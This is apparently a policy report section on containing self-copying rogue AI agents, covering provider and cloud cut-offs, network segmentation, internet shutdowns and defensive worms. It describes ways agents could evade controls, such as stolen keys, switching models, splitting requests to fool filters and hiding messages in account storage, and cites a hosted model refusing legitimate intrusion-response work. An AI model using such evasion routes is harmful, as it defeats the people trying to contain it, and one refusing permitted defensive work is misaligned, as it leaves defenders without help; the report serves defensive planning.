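Officials with the legal power to order a shutdown must be able to reach people who can carry it out. Each large AI, cloud and network company needs a contact who is available at any hour and has the authority to shut systems down. A general security address isn't enough, since whoever reads it may need approval from several managers before acting. Someone should call the contacts every few months to check their numbers, because people change jobs and lists go out of date, as ICANN's had before the Conficker worm.

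Responders also benefit from already knowing each other. Shostack and Dykstra found that informal networks of doctors and scientists were among the most valuable parts of the response to COVID-19, and they expect the same in a large cyber emergency. Mengesha and colleagues cite research showing that the response networks for the 2008 financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19 each formed during the crisis itself. They recommend choosing a lead institution for each type of AI crisis now, and checking which companies, suppliers and foreign regulators it can already call on. Both steps cost little and need no new law.

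Responders also need a way to talk that doesn't depend on the systems under attack. Agents inside a company's network could read its email and chat, and a shutdown might cut off the people managing the response. The usual alternatives are separate phones and accounts, satellite links, radio and a place to meet. CISA already coordinates a network of shortwave radio stations for emergencies and gives key officials priority on crowded phone networks. The operations centre that Faulhaber proposes would also help, since people in one room can keep working when the network fails.

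AI makes impersonation easier, so recipients need a way to check that an order is genuine. They might call the sender back on a number they already have, ask for a code agreed in person, or verify a digital signature with a key exchanged beforehand. Perez adds that both this check and the means of carrying out the order must be outside the control of the agent the order is meant to stop.

Governments can build on existing exercises. CISA runs Cyber Storm, a national exercise with companies, every two years. It also held two smaller exercises on AI incidents in 2024 and published a guide to voluntary information sharing in January 2025. The next exercise could go beyond discussion. Several providers could plant test accounts that share the same traces, send out a mock alert on a Saturday night, and measure how long it takes to find and suspend all the accounts. Government lawyers could prepare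 the matching orders and warrant applications at the same time.

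## Cutting agents off from AI providers and computing power

When an AI company learns that self-copying agents are using one of its models, it has to decide how much of its service to stop, from revoking a single key to shutting down everything. Broader measures require less information about the agents but cut off more innocent customers. The times in the table are rough estimates, counted from the decision to act.

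| Action | What the company must know first | Time needed | Who else loses service | How the agents could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke a key | Which key the agents are using | Minutes | The key's owner, if the agents stole it | Use another stolen key |
| Ban an account | Which account the agents are using, and whether it belongs to a victim | Minutes for one account, days to find thousands | Everyone who shares the account | Open accounts under false names, or buy access from a reseller |
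| Stop a type of task | What the agents' requests have in common | Minutes with an existing filter, weeks to train a new one | Security staff and others with similar requests | Disguise the requests, or use a model with weaker safeguards |
| Withdraw a model | Which model the agents are using | An hour or two | Every user of that model | Use another model |
| Block a region | Where the agents' requests come from | Hours | Every customer in the region | Send requests through machines elsewhere |
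| Pause the whole service | Only that the agents depend on it | Hours | Every customer | Use another company's service or an open-weight model |

### Keys and accounts

A company can revoke a stolen key almost at once, but only after someone notices the misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used a stolen key for about three weeks. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations using only stolen keys, switching between them so that the requests blended in with the owners' own. An outbreak spreading at the Toronto speeds could reach millions of machines in three weeks.

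Programs that carry their key inside them are easier to stop, because anyone who captures a copy can find the key and report it. SentinelOne's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* reports that a year-long search of VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files, found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys to AI services. Some of these files were malware, but others may have been ordinary programs whose developers had carelessly left a key inside, and agents could steal those keys too.

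Giving the owner a new key doesn't help if the thief is still on the owner's computer. Anthropic describes malware that kept collecting new logins after victims had reset the old ones. Before replacing the key, the company issuing it should therefore ask the owner to clean the machine. It should also keep a low spending limit on the new key for a while.

Accounts take longer to deal with than keys. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators usually review what a user was doing and, where they can, identify the user before banning the accounts. In an outbreak, it would be better to suspend an account first and investigate afterwards, since the company can lift a mistaken suspension in minutes.

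The number of accounts to ban could also be a problem. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, only part of the total. It accuses a single company, Alibaba of China, of using more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to send Claude nearly 3 million requests a day at the peak, to train its Qwen models on the answers. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. If each attack took 300 requests, in line with the Toronto tests, an operation of Alibaba's size could support about 10,000 attacks a day.

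Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation and ban them all together. It can also require users to prove their identity. This would slow the agents down, although one criminal group in Anthropic's report had already used automation to get past similar checks on other online services.

Automated monitoring finds only some misuse. Anthropic tested its monitor for detecting sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that the monitor caught eight attacks every time and never caught 20. In an outbreak, a monitor would have many more chances to detect the agents, because thousands of copies would be making similar requests. The provider would probably find the first few accounts used by the agents quickly but take a very long time to find the last few.

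### Filters, withdrawn models and regional blocks

AI providers can block hacking requests without knowing which accounts the agents are using. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, which has especially strong safeguards, and eventually gave up. They switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival American company's best model because they thought the safeguards on those were weaker. To stop agents, filters would therefore have to cover every capable model, including older ones that companies still sell.

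Attackers can also disguise their requests. The state-backed hackers whom Anthropic caught in 2025 told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. They also split each attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. A filter that checks each request separately would probably miss a careful agent doing the same thing. Filters that cover an account's whole activity have a better chance of catching it, and Anthropic eventually detected the hackers from their sustained pattern of requests.

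A provider that withdraws a model, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos in June 2026, does not have to tell good requests from bad ones. The benefit would last only if the agents could not switch to a different model. One experimental program that Google found in 2025 was set to request the "latest" version of a Gemini model, so it would have kept working when Google retired the old version.

Present evidence suggests that blocking access by region would be a weak defence. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but it says the Chinese company Moonshot accessed Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Agents with captured machines in many countries could disguise their location in the same way at no cost. A regional block would mainly stop legitimate customers, though it might delay the agents very early on if nearly all the infected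 machines were in one place and contacted the provider directly.

### Attackers who lost their access

AI companies have cut several attackers off from hosted services. These cases give some idea of how the process works, although none of the attacks was an outbreak and the companies have rarely published exact times.

The best-documented case is the espionage campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that it believes worked for the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them over the next ten days, and warned the victims.

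Ten days may be reasonable in a spying case, where investigators learn by watching and want to find every victim, but it would be far too long in an outbreak. At the Toronto speeds, the number of infected machines would grow roughly 75- to 250-fold in ten days, though each ban during that time would presumably slow the growth.

Google's case involved something closer to a self-copying program. In early June 2025 its researchers found PROMPTFLUX, an experimental piece of malware that used Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus software wouldn't recognise it. One version did this every hour. PROMPTFLUX also tried to copy itself to USB drives and shared network folders, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). Google had disabled the accounts and other resources behind it by 5 November, five months after the discovery.

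Google could have stopped every copy of the hourly version of PROMPTFLUX from changing further by revoking one API key, because the program instructed Gemini to keep the same key in each rewritten copy. The copies would have stayed on people's computers, but ordinary antivirus software could then have been updated to detect them. This is a weak test of a cut-off, though, because the program could not yet break into a machine and was probably still in development.

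The SesameOp back door depended on OpenAI in a different way. The attackers left encrypted commands in an OpenAI account, and the infected machine collected them and posted back the results. Microsoft (2025) found the back door in July 2025, on the network of an organisation where the intruders had been for several months. Microsoft told OpenAI, which disabled the API key and the account. Microsoft's article of 3 November gives no date for this, so they could have stayed active for up to about four months after the discovery.

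The SesameOp account never asked a model to do anything, so checking only prompts and answers would have revealed nothing. Agents in an outbreak could leave each other messages in the same way, on an AI company's servers or on almost any other public service. AI companies therefore need to check a suspicious account's stored files and settings as well as its conversations.

Russian government hackers used another program, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine in June 2025. It used a Qwen model to write the commands for finding and copying documents. Google says PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware it had seen query a language model in a live operation. The model ran on Hugging Face's service, which the hackers probably accessed with stolen credentials. Hugging Face could revoke those credentials, but Qwen is open-weight, so the hackers could run the same model elsewhere.

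### Why AI companies need to act together

If only one company cuts agents off, they may just switch to a competitor. Many ordinary programs already use a gateway, software that passes requests to whichever company's model the user has chosen, so switching takes only a change of settings. Criminals use gateways too. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that automatically switched to its victims' keys as soon as it stole them, and then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days.

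The effect of a cutoff depends on the best model the agents can still reach. Suppose that an outbreak starts with a doubling time of 30 hours and that its growth rate is proportional to the model's success rate in the Palisade tests, which was 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 33% for the best open-weight model. If the agents had to fall back on the open-weight model, the doubling time would rise to about 74 hours, and ten days of growth would multiply the number of infected machines by about 10 instead of 256. But if even one company with an equally good model didn't cut them off, the agents could switch to that model and keep spreading almost as fast. Most of the benefit therefore comes only once every provider of a strong model takes part.

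The proportional growth is an assumption, and the Palisade targets were easy. The gap between models could be wider against well-defended machines, which would make a joint cut-off more valuable. But the gap will shrink as open-weight models improve.

The Frontier Model Forum is the natural place to organise a cutoff. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a US congressional subcommittee that its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also run the three largest cloud businesses, so the same group could cut agents off from rented computers. But the forum has no Chinese members, and it leaves out xAI and the many small companies that host open-weight models for customers.

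The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes its members' 2025 agreement to share information about threats, weaknesses and worrying new abilities in their models. The forum's *Progress Update* reports that the companies have since exchanged information about security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company Alphabet also announced that they would use the forum to share information about Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). So fierce competitors will cooperate against a common threat, at least when it threatens their business, but they have not promised to suspend anyone based on the information they share.

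To act together, the companies would first need something they can all search for in their traffic. The standing instructions in the agents' harness are a good candidate, because every copy is likely to send them with its requests. SentinelOne's researchers already find malware by searching files for such instructions. Network addresses and payment details would also be useful to all the companies. A key is useful only to the company that issued it, so whoever captures a copy of the agent should send each company its own keys. The agents might reword their instructions, so the companies would need to update their shared list every few hours.

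They would also have to agree beforehand on how much evidence each step requires. For example, an exact match with the harness text might justify suspending one account for 24 hours without further discussion. Evidence that agents had copied themselves between organisations might justify turning on the strictest hacking filters for everyone. The companies could reserve withdrawing whole models for an outbreak that kept growing after both steps. Without such an agreement, each company would have a reason to wait, because the first to act would lose customers and the agents would move to another provider.

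Competition and privacy law could limit how companies coordinate. An agreement between competitors to refuse the same customer carries more legal risk than an exchange of security information. Unless a government has made it clear that joint emergency suspensions are legal, it is safer for the companies to share evidence and then each decide for itself. The forum's existing arrangements already include checks on competition law, which its lawyers could build on. European data protection law accepts network security as a reason for handling personal data, as long as companies handle no more than is strictly necessary. Sharing harness text and account details should be easier to justify than sharing customers' conversations.

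A joint cut-off would also suspend many victims of theft, who would need a quick way to regain access. Each company could keep a separate phone line for suspended customers, check their identity against records from before the outbreak, and issue new keys that work only from named machines. If customers already gave each agent its own key, the company could revoke one without stopping the rest. MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, sells a similar control for use inside a business, called "Agent Kill Switch". Axios reports that an operator can use it to stop one request, one session, one agent or the whole company account. A business could use it to shut down its own agents if attackers took them over, but not to stop anyone else's.

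### Defenders use the same models

Filters and shutdowns also affect the people fighting an outbreak. When Hugging Face investigated an intrusion in July 2026, Anthropic's hosted models Opus and Fable "refused a large part of that work", according to a later company report that Fortune (2026) quotes. Hugging Face switched to running Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own machines, and says this also meant that the stolen passwords in the intruder's commands did not have to leave the company.

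If AI companies tightened their hacking filters during an outbreak, they would refuse thousands of investigators at once. They could reduce the damage by approving known defenders in advance. Thieves would target the approved accounts, as Anthropic has already seen attackers try to reach restricted models through AI companies' suppliers and trusted-access programmes. The companies would need to tie each approved account to particular machines and watch it closely.

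Pausing the whole service would also cut off AI companies' own investigators from the models they use. Anthropic's team relied heavily on Claude to sort through the data from the 2025 espionage case. A company planning for a full shutdown would be wise to keep a separate copy of its best model for this work, on computers that customers' requests cannot reach.

Other organisations are thinking about having a model of their own. SANS, a security training institute, reports that security leaders raised this more often than any other subject at a debriefing on the Hugging Face intrusion. It warns that setting up a model takes weeks, so the model has to be ready before an emergency. It recommends that small teams pay a provider for access to a suitable model rather than buy GPUs, and use a harness that works with any model.

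This is sensible advice for a single intrusion, where the danger is that the model refuses to help. In an outbreak, the provider might be under attack or have stopped its service. National response teams, large network operators and cloud companies should probably have at least one model running on hardware they own. They should test it for hidden behaviour before using it. SANS says Hugging Face's team had not yet done this with its own model.

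### Rented computers and data centres

AI companies cannot shut off agents that run an open-weight model on rented GPUs, but the cloud company renting out the GPUs can. It knows who is paying, what hardware they have, and which addresses their machines contact, though it usually cannot see what the model is writing. If a new customer's GPU machines were trying to connect to thousands of unrelated computers, the cloud company would have reason to call the customer, and to suspend the account if nobody answered.

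If the cloud company deletes a machine running an agent, it also deletes the agent's instructions, its list of targets and any keys it had stolen. If the company instead disconnects the machine from the network and keeps its contents, the agent can't spread and investigators can study it. Disconnecting is also less disruptive for a customer whose account the agents have taken over, because the company can isolate the GPU machines and leave the customer's website running.

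Agents cut off by one cloud company could rent from another, so cloud companies need to act together as much as AI companies do. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) recommends strong identity checks at cloud companies, online banks and websites where people hire freelancers, since a runaway agent might use any of these to get money or hardware. The checks would mainly hinder agents from opening new accounts, and would do little to stop them from using stolen accounts whose owners had already passed the checks.

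Shutting down an entire data centre is technically simple, and Barnett and colleagues think it would work if the agents were confined to data centres. It would rarely be the best choice, because a commercial data centre may serve thousands of customers and its operator can normally turn off just a few machines. A full shutdown makes more sense if the agents have taken over the software that manages the building's computers, because the operator then can't trust commands sent through that software. Staff would have to unplug network cables or cut the power by hand. Unplugging the cables first would be better, since that stops the spread, preserves the evidence and takes less time to undo.

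The operator would also have to know which buildings to shut down. Axios points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so they can't be shut off in one place. In July 2026, even OpenAI at first missed one of the versions of its own model that it was trying to shut down.

### Chips that need a licence

Some researchers want to build the off switch into the hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would check for a valid operating licence from a trusted body and stop running without one. Existing chips contain versions of the necessary technology, Axios reports, but engineers would have to strengthen them against determined attempts to bypass the check. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to agree to require the licence check.

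Barnett and colleagues rate how close various controls are to being usable. They give the highest rating, which means no technical obstacle remains, to inspecting data centres and restricting what happens inside them. Controls built into chips get the lowest rating, which is for ideas without working prototypes. Even if such controls were developed, chips sold earlier would stay in use for years without them.

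Even a perfect licensing system would be awkward to use in an outbreak, because the GPUs the agents had captured would belong to legitimate owners with valid licences. The licensing body would need to know which GPUs these were, and by then somebody could usually call the owner or have the machine disconnected. Licensing would be more useful when the owner refused to cooperate or couldn't be found.

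The length of the licence matters too. If licences lasted 30 days and expired on different dates, half of the captured chips would still be running 15 days after the licensing body stopped renewing them. An outbreak that doubled every 30 hours could grow about 4,000 times in those 15 days. Licences that lasted a few hours would solve this, but then a fault at the licensing body, or an attack on it, could stop hospitals' and companies' AI systems around the world the same day.

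### Machines beyond anyone's reach

None of these measures would stop an open-weight model running on stolen or privately owned machines. The Toronto agents were designed to run this way, so Guan and colleagues regard AI companies' refusals and limits as irrelevant to them. Today's gaming computers and office workstations have no remote off switch, and Barnett and colleagues give controls on consumer hardware their lowest readiness rating.

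Barnett and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could shut down an AI system that had spread widely across personal computers. As last resorts, they suggest research into switching off parts of the electricity grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulses, and using powerful cyber weapons. Even apart from the harm it would do, a power cut seems a poor choice because laptops would keep running on their batteries, and any agent that had saved itself to a disk could start again when the power came back. An electromagnetic pulse would destroy the defenders' computers along with the infected ones. Leaving infected computers switched on and stopping the agents from reaching new ones would be more practical.

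## Stopping the spread across the network

Defenders can cut the agents' connections at any level, from one computer's network cable to the links between continents. An outbreak shrinks once each copy makes, on average, less than one other copy before somebody stops it. At the Toronto speeds, infections would double about every 30 hours, so each copy would take over a new machine roughly every 43 hours. If defenders could cut off the average infected machine sooner than that, the outbreak would die out without anyone disconnecting the rest of the internet.

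### Isolating machines and dividing networks

The mildest measure is to isolate one infected machine. Its owner can pull out the network cable, or a company's IT staff can disconnect it remotely, through security software on the machine or at the switch that connects it to the network. The switch is safer because an agent with administrator control might disable the software. If the owner doesn't respond, the internet provider can cut the connection.

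Infected machines can be hard to find. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing agents by their internet addresses, but warn that this could be effectively impossible, for example if many copies were running on people's own computers. When defenders do find an infected machine, its records may show which machine attacked it and which ones it has attacked since. In an outbreak built like the Toronto one, a small device would also lead them to the GPU machine that does its reasoning.

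A company can't isolate infected machines it hasn't found, but it can limit what they reach by dividing its network into segments. Guan and colleagues call their test network a worst case because every machine on it could contact every other. They recommend very small segments, in which a machine can reach only the few others it needs, and "zero trust" systems, which check a user's identity and permissions at every request, even from inside the company. Neither defence depends on recognising the attack, so both should still help when each copy attacks differently.

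*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) offers a simple model of how dividing a network into segments limits an outbreak. The model concerns large groups of AI agents at financial firms, but the same reasoning applies to machines. Let *β* be the average number of others that each compromised agent compromises. If *β* is below 1, the outbreak ends after a handful of cases, however large the network. If *β* is above 1, it can reach a share *S* of the network, where *S* = 1 − e^(−*βS*). Dividing the network into *m* sealed parts lowers that share to *S*/*m*. With *β* = 2, for example, an outbreak could reach about 80% of an undivided network but only 8% of one with ten parts.

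That calculation assumes the attack starts in one part. According to the same work, this may not hold for AI attackers, which can look for ways in with almost no effort. If agents entered all ten parts separately, they could again reach 80% of the machines. In an internet-wide outbreak, any part with machines exposed to the internet would face this danger, so a company should prioritize sealing off the parts that don't need outside access.

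Staff can also carry an infection past a barrier. In August 2003, during a discussion of a Windows worm among network operators, Vern (2003), in *Obviously they didn't filter 135, 137-139, 445, and 4444 inbound*, reported that several sites that filtered incoming traffic had still caught the worm from laptops that people brought in. An agent could similarly use stolen passwords to cross a barrier, because the barrier lets authorised users through.

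Companies need to prepare network segments in advance. Staff can switch on tested rules within minutes, but if they write the rules during an outbreak, they will probably block something the business depends on or leave a gap to avoid blocking it.

### How fast and how widely providers would have to act

Internet providers can block traffic between organisations in two main ways. They can refuse all traffic from the addresses of infected machines, or they can drop any traffic that contains a pattern known to belong to the worm. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) used simulations to find out how quickly each method would have to work.

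The simulated worm resembled Code Red. There were 360,000 vulnerable machines among about 4.3 billion possible addresses, and each infected machine tried ten random addresses a second. In the first set of tests, every uninfected machine on the internet took part in the defence and learned of each infection after a fixed delay. The researchers counted a defence as fully effective if no more than 1% of vulnerable machines were infected after 24 hours. They assumed specialists would need at least that long to prepare a repair.

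This result also had to hold in 95 of every 100 simulations, because a worm that happens to find a few vulnerable machines early can spread much faster than average. After four hours without defence, the worm had infected an average of 55% of the vulnerable machines, but in some simulations it had reached 80%.

Address blocking worked if defenders blocked each machine less than 20 minutes after it was infected. An infected machine took 20 minutes, on average, to infect another, so defenders usually blocked it before it could spread the worm. With a longer delay, the worm would eventually reach every vulnerable machine, and with a two-hour delay it did so within a day. Content filtering could start as late as two hours after the outbreak began, because one pattern identified every copy of the worm, including those defenders had not yet found.

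Faster worms left defenders much less time. If each machine tried 100 addresses a second, defenders had to block addresses within 3 minutes, or filter content within 18, to keep infections to 10%. At 1,000 addresses a second, even content filtering had to start within about two minutes.

In practice, only some networks would take part. To test the effect of partial participation, the researchers placed 338,652 of the machines that Code Red had infected on a map of the internet's networks as of 19 July 2001. They assumed content filtering with a two-hour delay. When three-quarters of the networks filtered traffic entering and leaving their customers' systems, the worm still reached more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines within a day. Filtering by the largest carriers worked far better, because they could also filter traffic passing through their networks. The worm reached fewer than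 half of the vulnerable machines when the 20 largest carriers took part, and less than 5% when the 40 largest did.

Filters on the 100 largest networks could not contain a worm that tried 100 addresses a second. The filters covered 99.7% of the routes between networks and started in under a second, but the worm still infected at least 18% of the vulnerable machines through the remaining routes. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences would have to be automatic, start within minutes and cover nearly all of the internet's routes.

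### When each copy attacks differently

Defenders would have much more time against AI agents than they had against Code Red. If the time limits scale with how long a copy takes to find its next victim, defenders would have about 43 hours to block each address at the Toronto speeds. With the same number of vulnerable machines, they would have about eleven days to start filtering content. The largest carriers could organise a filter in that time if they knew what to look for.

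Content filtering works only if every copy sends something recognisable. *Internet Quarantine* notes that if a worm changed its form for each victim, defenders might need a separate pattern for every infected machine, which would make content filtering no better than address blocking. In that case, the eleven days would shrink to 43 hours. The Toronto agents worked out a new attack for each target, so their attacks might share little that a filter could match. Most internet traffic is also now encrypted, so a provider can usually see which machines are communicating and how much they send, but not what they are sending.

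Address blocking doesn't need a shared pattern, but defenders still have to detect each infected machine. The simulation assumed that they never missed one and never flagged a healthy machine by mistake. That was a fair simplification for Code Red, which was easy to detect because it contacted random addresses, many of them unused. An agent that logs in with a stolen password may look like an employee. The Toronto agents did leave consistent traces, such as trying the same stolen passwords on many machines, but Guan and colleagues say this was only because they hadn't built the agents to hide.

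An outbreak can keep growing even if defenders miss only a small share of infected machines. If it spread at the Toronto speeds, and defenders instantly isolated nine out of every ten newly infected machines but never found the tenth, the number of hidden machines would double about every twelve and a half days. Doubling would take ten times as long as it would without isolation, which would greatly help the people cleaning machines.

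The number of vulnerable machines would also be less certain, because an agent can try whatever weakness it finds. And the internet has changed since 2001. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) points out that large content companies now often exchange traffic over private links and cables. Filtering by the 40 largest carriers would therefore probably cover less than it did in the simulation, unless these companies and the big cloud providers filtered traffic too.

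Another idea from the Code Red years was to limit how often each machine may contact new addresses. *Internet Quarantine* estimates that this could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten if every machine did it, though growth would still be exponential. It would probably do much less against agents, because they spend most of their time waiting for the model's output. Providers might do better to look for the large transfers that occur when an agent copies its model to a new machine. The files would probably be tens of gigabytes for a model like the one in Toronto. Such transfers could look like backups or video, so they would be a reason to contact the machine's owner rather than disconnect the machine.

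Blocking an IP address can cut off many people who share it, and the blocklist goes out of date as the agents take over new machines. Blocking a domain name is more precise, and the Conficker group showed that registries will cooperate. But it helps only if the agents depend on particular domain names. They can instead contact each other by IP address, or leave messages on a popular website that nobody would want to block.

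### Disconnecting a country

Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce the addresses it can reach. If a country's carriers all withdraw these announcements, traffic from abroad no longer has a route in. A government would normally order the carriers to do this. This is fairly simple where a few companies control the international links, but much harder in a country like the United States. Vermeer thinks withdrawing the routes of all the largest US-based carriers might isolate the country, but getting them all to act at once would be difficult.

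Satellite links and private cables could still connect a country that has cut itself off from the global internet. More seriously, disconnection does nothing about agents already inside the country. If it had 100 infected machines when it disconnected, and infections kept doubling every 30 hours, it would have about 25,600 ten days later. Disconnection therefore makes most sense while a country has few or no infections, or when the agents inside depend on a model or server abroad. In other cases, it mainly prevents defenders from getting software updates and outside help.

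### RAND's three last resorts

Vermeer examined more extreme measures against an AI that had spread worldwide, or soon would, and threatened the survival of the US government or human well-being on a large scale. He chose three options that might reach the whole world and that the United States could conceivably carry out alone at short notice: shutting down the internet, damaging electronics with nuclear explosions in space, and releasing AI built to fight the rogue AI. He found none of them reliable, because each would work only under conditions that are unlikely to hold.

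#### A global internet shutdown

The United States could try to shut down the internet by getting the world's largest carriers to withdraw their routes at about the same time. Most of these carriers are probably outside the country, and no official list of them exists. Automatic systems might also reverse such a large change. Even if the routes stayed withdrawn, capable agents might build new ones through smaller networks.

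The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, would be an easier target, but people need it much more than agents do. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system through nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of the organisations have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If all the root servers stopped, other servers would use saved records for a while, but most lookups would fail after about a day. An agent that kept a list of numerical addresses could continue working, while the people trying to stop it would lose their websites and email.

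Physically cutting the connections would be harder to get around. But more than 1,000 exchange points join the world's networks, and more than 600 undersea cables are active or planned. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most internet traffic. He says it would be physically impossible to cut everything quickly enough to be useful.

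All three methods would only contain the agents. People would still have to remove them, and organise that work without the internet. Gruetzemacher replies that a shutdown doesn't have to be complete to disrupt an AI, although he accepts that copies would probably keep spreading. This is a fair point, since slowing an outbreak is useful, but it is a weaker argument for a global shutdown because a partial cut would also slow the responders.

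#### An electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics by causing sudden high voltages in wires. At its strongest, the pulse could induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna. But each explosion would produce a field close to that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

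Nobody knows how much equipment an electromagnetic pulse would destroy. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the field tenfold, so the pulse might destroy the power lines that hospitals need but leave data centres working. Countries with nuclear weapons could also mistake the explosions used to create the pulse for the start of a nuclear attack. Vermeer argues that if responders knew where the AI was running, it would be better to cut the power there. If they didn't know, they could hardly be sure that the pulse would harm the AI more than it harmed them.

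#### AI that fights AI

Vermeer describes two kinds of defensive AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto machines and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would break into infected machines and remove the rogue AI. He considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, but they are still highly speculative.

The main problem is keeping the hunter AI under control. Restrictions tight enough to make it safe might cause it to lose to an opponent that has none, but if it had enough freedom to win, it might become a second rogue AI. Vermeer sees one possible advantage for the defenders. Their AI could use whole data centres while the agents had to steal their computing power, which might make up for the restrictions.

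His pessimism applies only to measures that one country could take worldwide at short notice. He deliberately left out dividing networks and cutting power to particular data centres, both of which he thinks are probably essential to any strategy. He also concludes that governments would have better options if they planned together before a crisis.

### What happened when people released helpful worms

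The idea of a program that spreads to do good is almost as old as the worm. In the early 1970s, a program called Reaper moved around the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, removing an experimental program called Creeper. Researchers at Xerox later built worms to do useful work on the company's computers, and one malfunctioned overnight and crashed machines throughout the building.

The clearest warning is the Welchia worm of August 2003. A week earlier, the Blaster worm had begun infecting Windows machines through a flaw that Microsoft had patched in July. Welchia entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine. Its unknown author also programmed it to remove itself in 2004.

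Welchia sent out so many test messages while looking for machines to fix that it overwhelmed the networks it was supposed to help. Rowe (2003), head of technology at Oakland University in Michigan, wrote in *Urgent* that these messages "effectively stopped all traffic" there, although a recent power cut had added to the trouble. Internet News' *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* quotes the security firm Symantec's complaint that Welchia was preventing administrators from cleaning up after Blaster.

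Welchia's best-known victim was the Navy Marine Corps Intranet, which had about 100,000 users. Weaver (2003), in *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, cites a report that three-quarters of the network was unusable, and calls the episode the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003) reports that Welchia caused the network's first serious shutdown, and that a Navy captain described it as an unintentional denial-of-service attack. IT World Canada, however, reports a Navy statement that the network never went offline and that the worm reached only its unclassified part. Route Fifty's *Navy fences in Welchia worm* (2003) reports that the Navy's contractor began installing an antivirus update for Welchia within minutes of the update's release, but by then many machines already had the worm.

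A defensive AI agent would probably not flood networks in the same way, because it would work slowly and choose its targets. But it would still change strangers' machines without knowing what they were for, and restarting a computer that controls medical equipment could do more harm than leaving it infected. Defenders would also struggle to tell friendly agents from rogue ones, since both would break into machines and install copies of themselves. A built-in expiry date would offer little protection, since Welchia had one and did its worst damage in the first few days. Digital vermin would be even harder to justify, because they would take computing power from the machine's owner as well as from the rogue AI.

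Clark, in *Import AI 467*, suggests that people may have to release defensive agents onto the internet to act as "white blood cells". Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their own agent to find and fix weaknesses, and *Hephaestus* (2026) proposes research into limited groups of defensive agents at network boundaries. Such agents are less risky if an organisation runs them on its own machines, because they don't have to break in or copy themselves. The organisation can also test them on a few machines first and switch them off if something goes wrong. These agents would not reach the neglected machines that Welchia reached, but the police could clean some of those under a warrant, as the FBI did with PlugX.

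### Circuit breakers and escalation

In his 2026 scheme, Gruetzemacher tries to match the severity of the response to the incident. The scheme covers only catastrophic incidents, in which AI systems are outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly. Such an incident is accidental if it comes from the way systems interact, for example when many agents start reinforcing one another's behaviour, and adversarial if an AI deliberately resists human control. The table shows the responses he proposes for each type.

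| Class | Limits on essential infrastructure | Accidental: circuit breakers | Adversarial: escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor, affecting one data centre at most | Automatic off switches, sandboxes, and points where a person must approve the next step | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI |
| 1 | Serious | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks, emergency limits on computing | Division or shutdown of networks, denial of computing power, joint international action |
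| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns in several countries at once, and separation of their infrastructure | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic damage |

The circuit breakers are automatic, like those that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast or the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. Each step of an escalation stays in place until officials confirm that the threat is gone. A class of measures becomes appropriate when the incident threatens about as much damage as the measures would cause.

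Gruetzemacher wants a circuit breaker to disconnect the system by default if the breaker is tampered with. This is sensible for an AI laboratory but dangerous for a hospital or a power grid, because agents could cause a shutdown just by tampering with the breaker.

Self-copying agents fall mainly on the adversarial side of the scheme. One of Gruetzemacher's examples is a swarm of fairly unsophisticated agents spread so widely across cloud and household machines that it is hard to remove. The scheme has no obvious place for agents that a criminal releases and still directs, because someone controls them.

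Responders would have trouble telling accidental incidents from adversarial ones in time. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that making this distinction is very important and that his framework doesn't explain how. The RAND exercise didn't test it, because Smith and colleagues told participants what they were facing before the second half.

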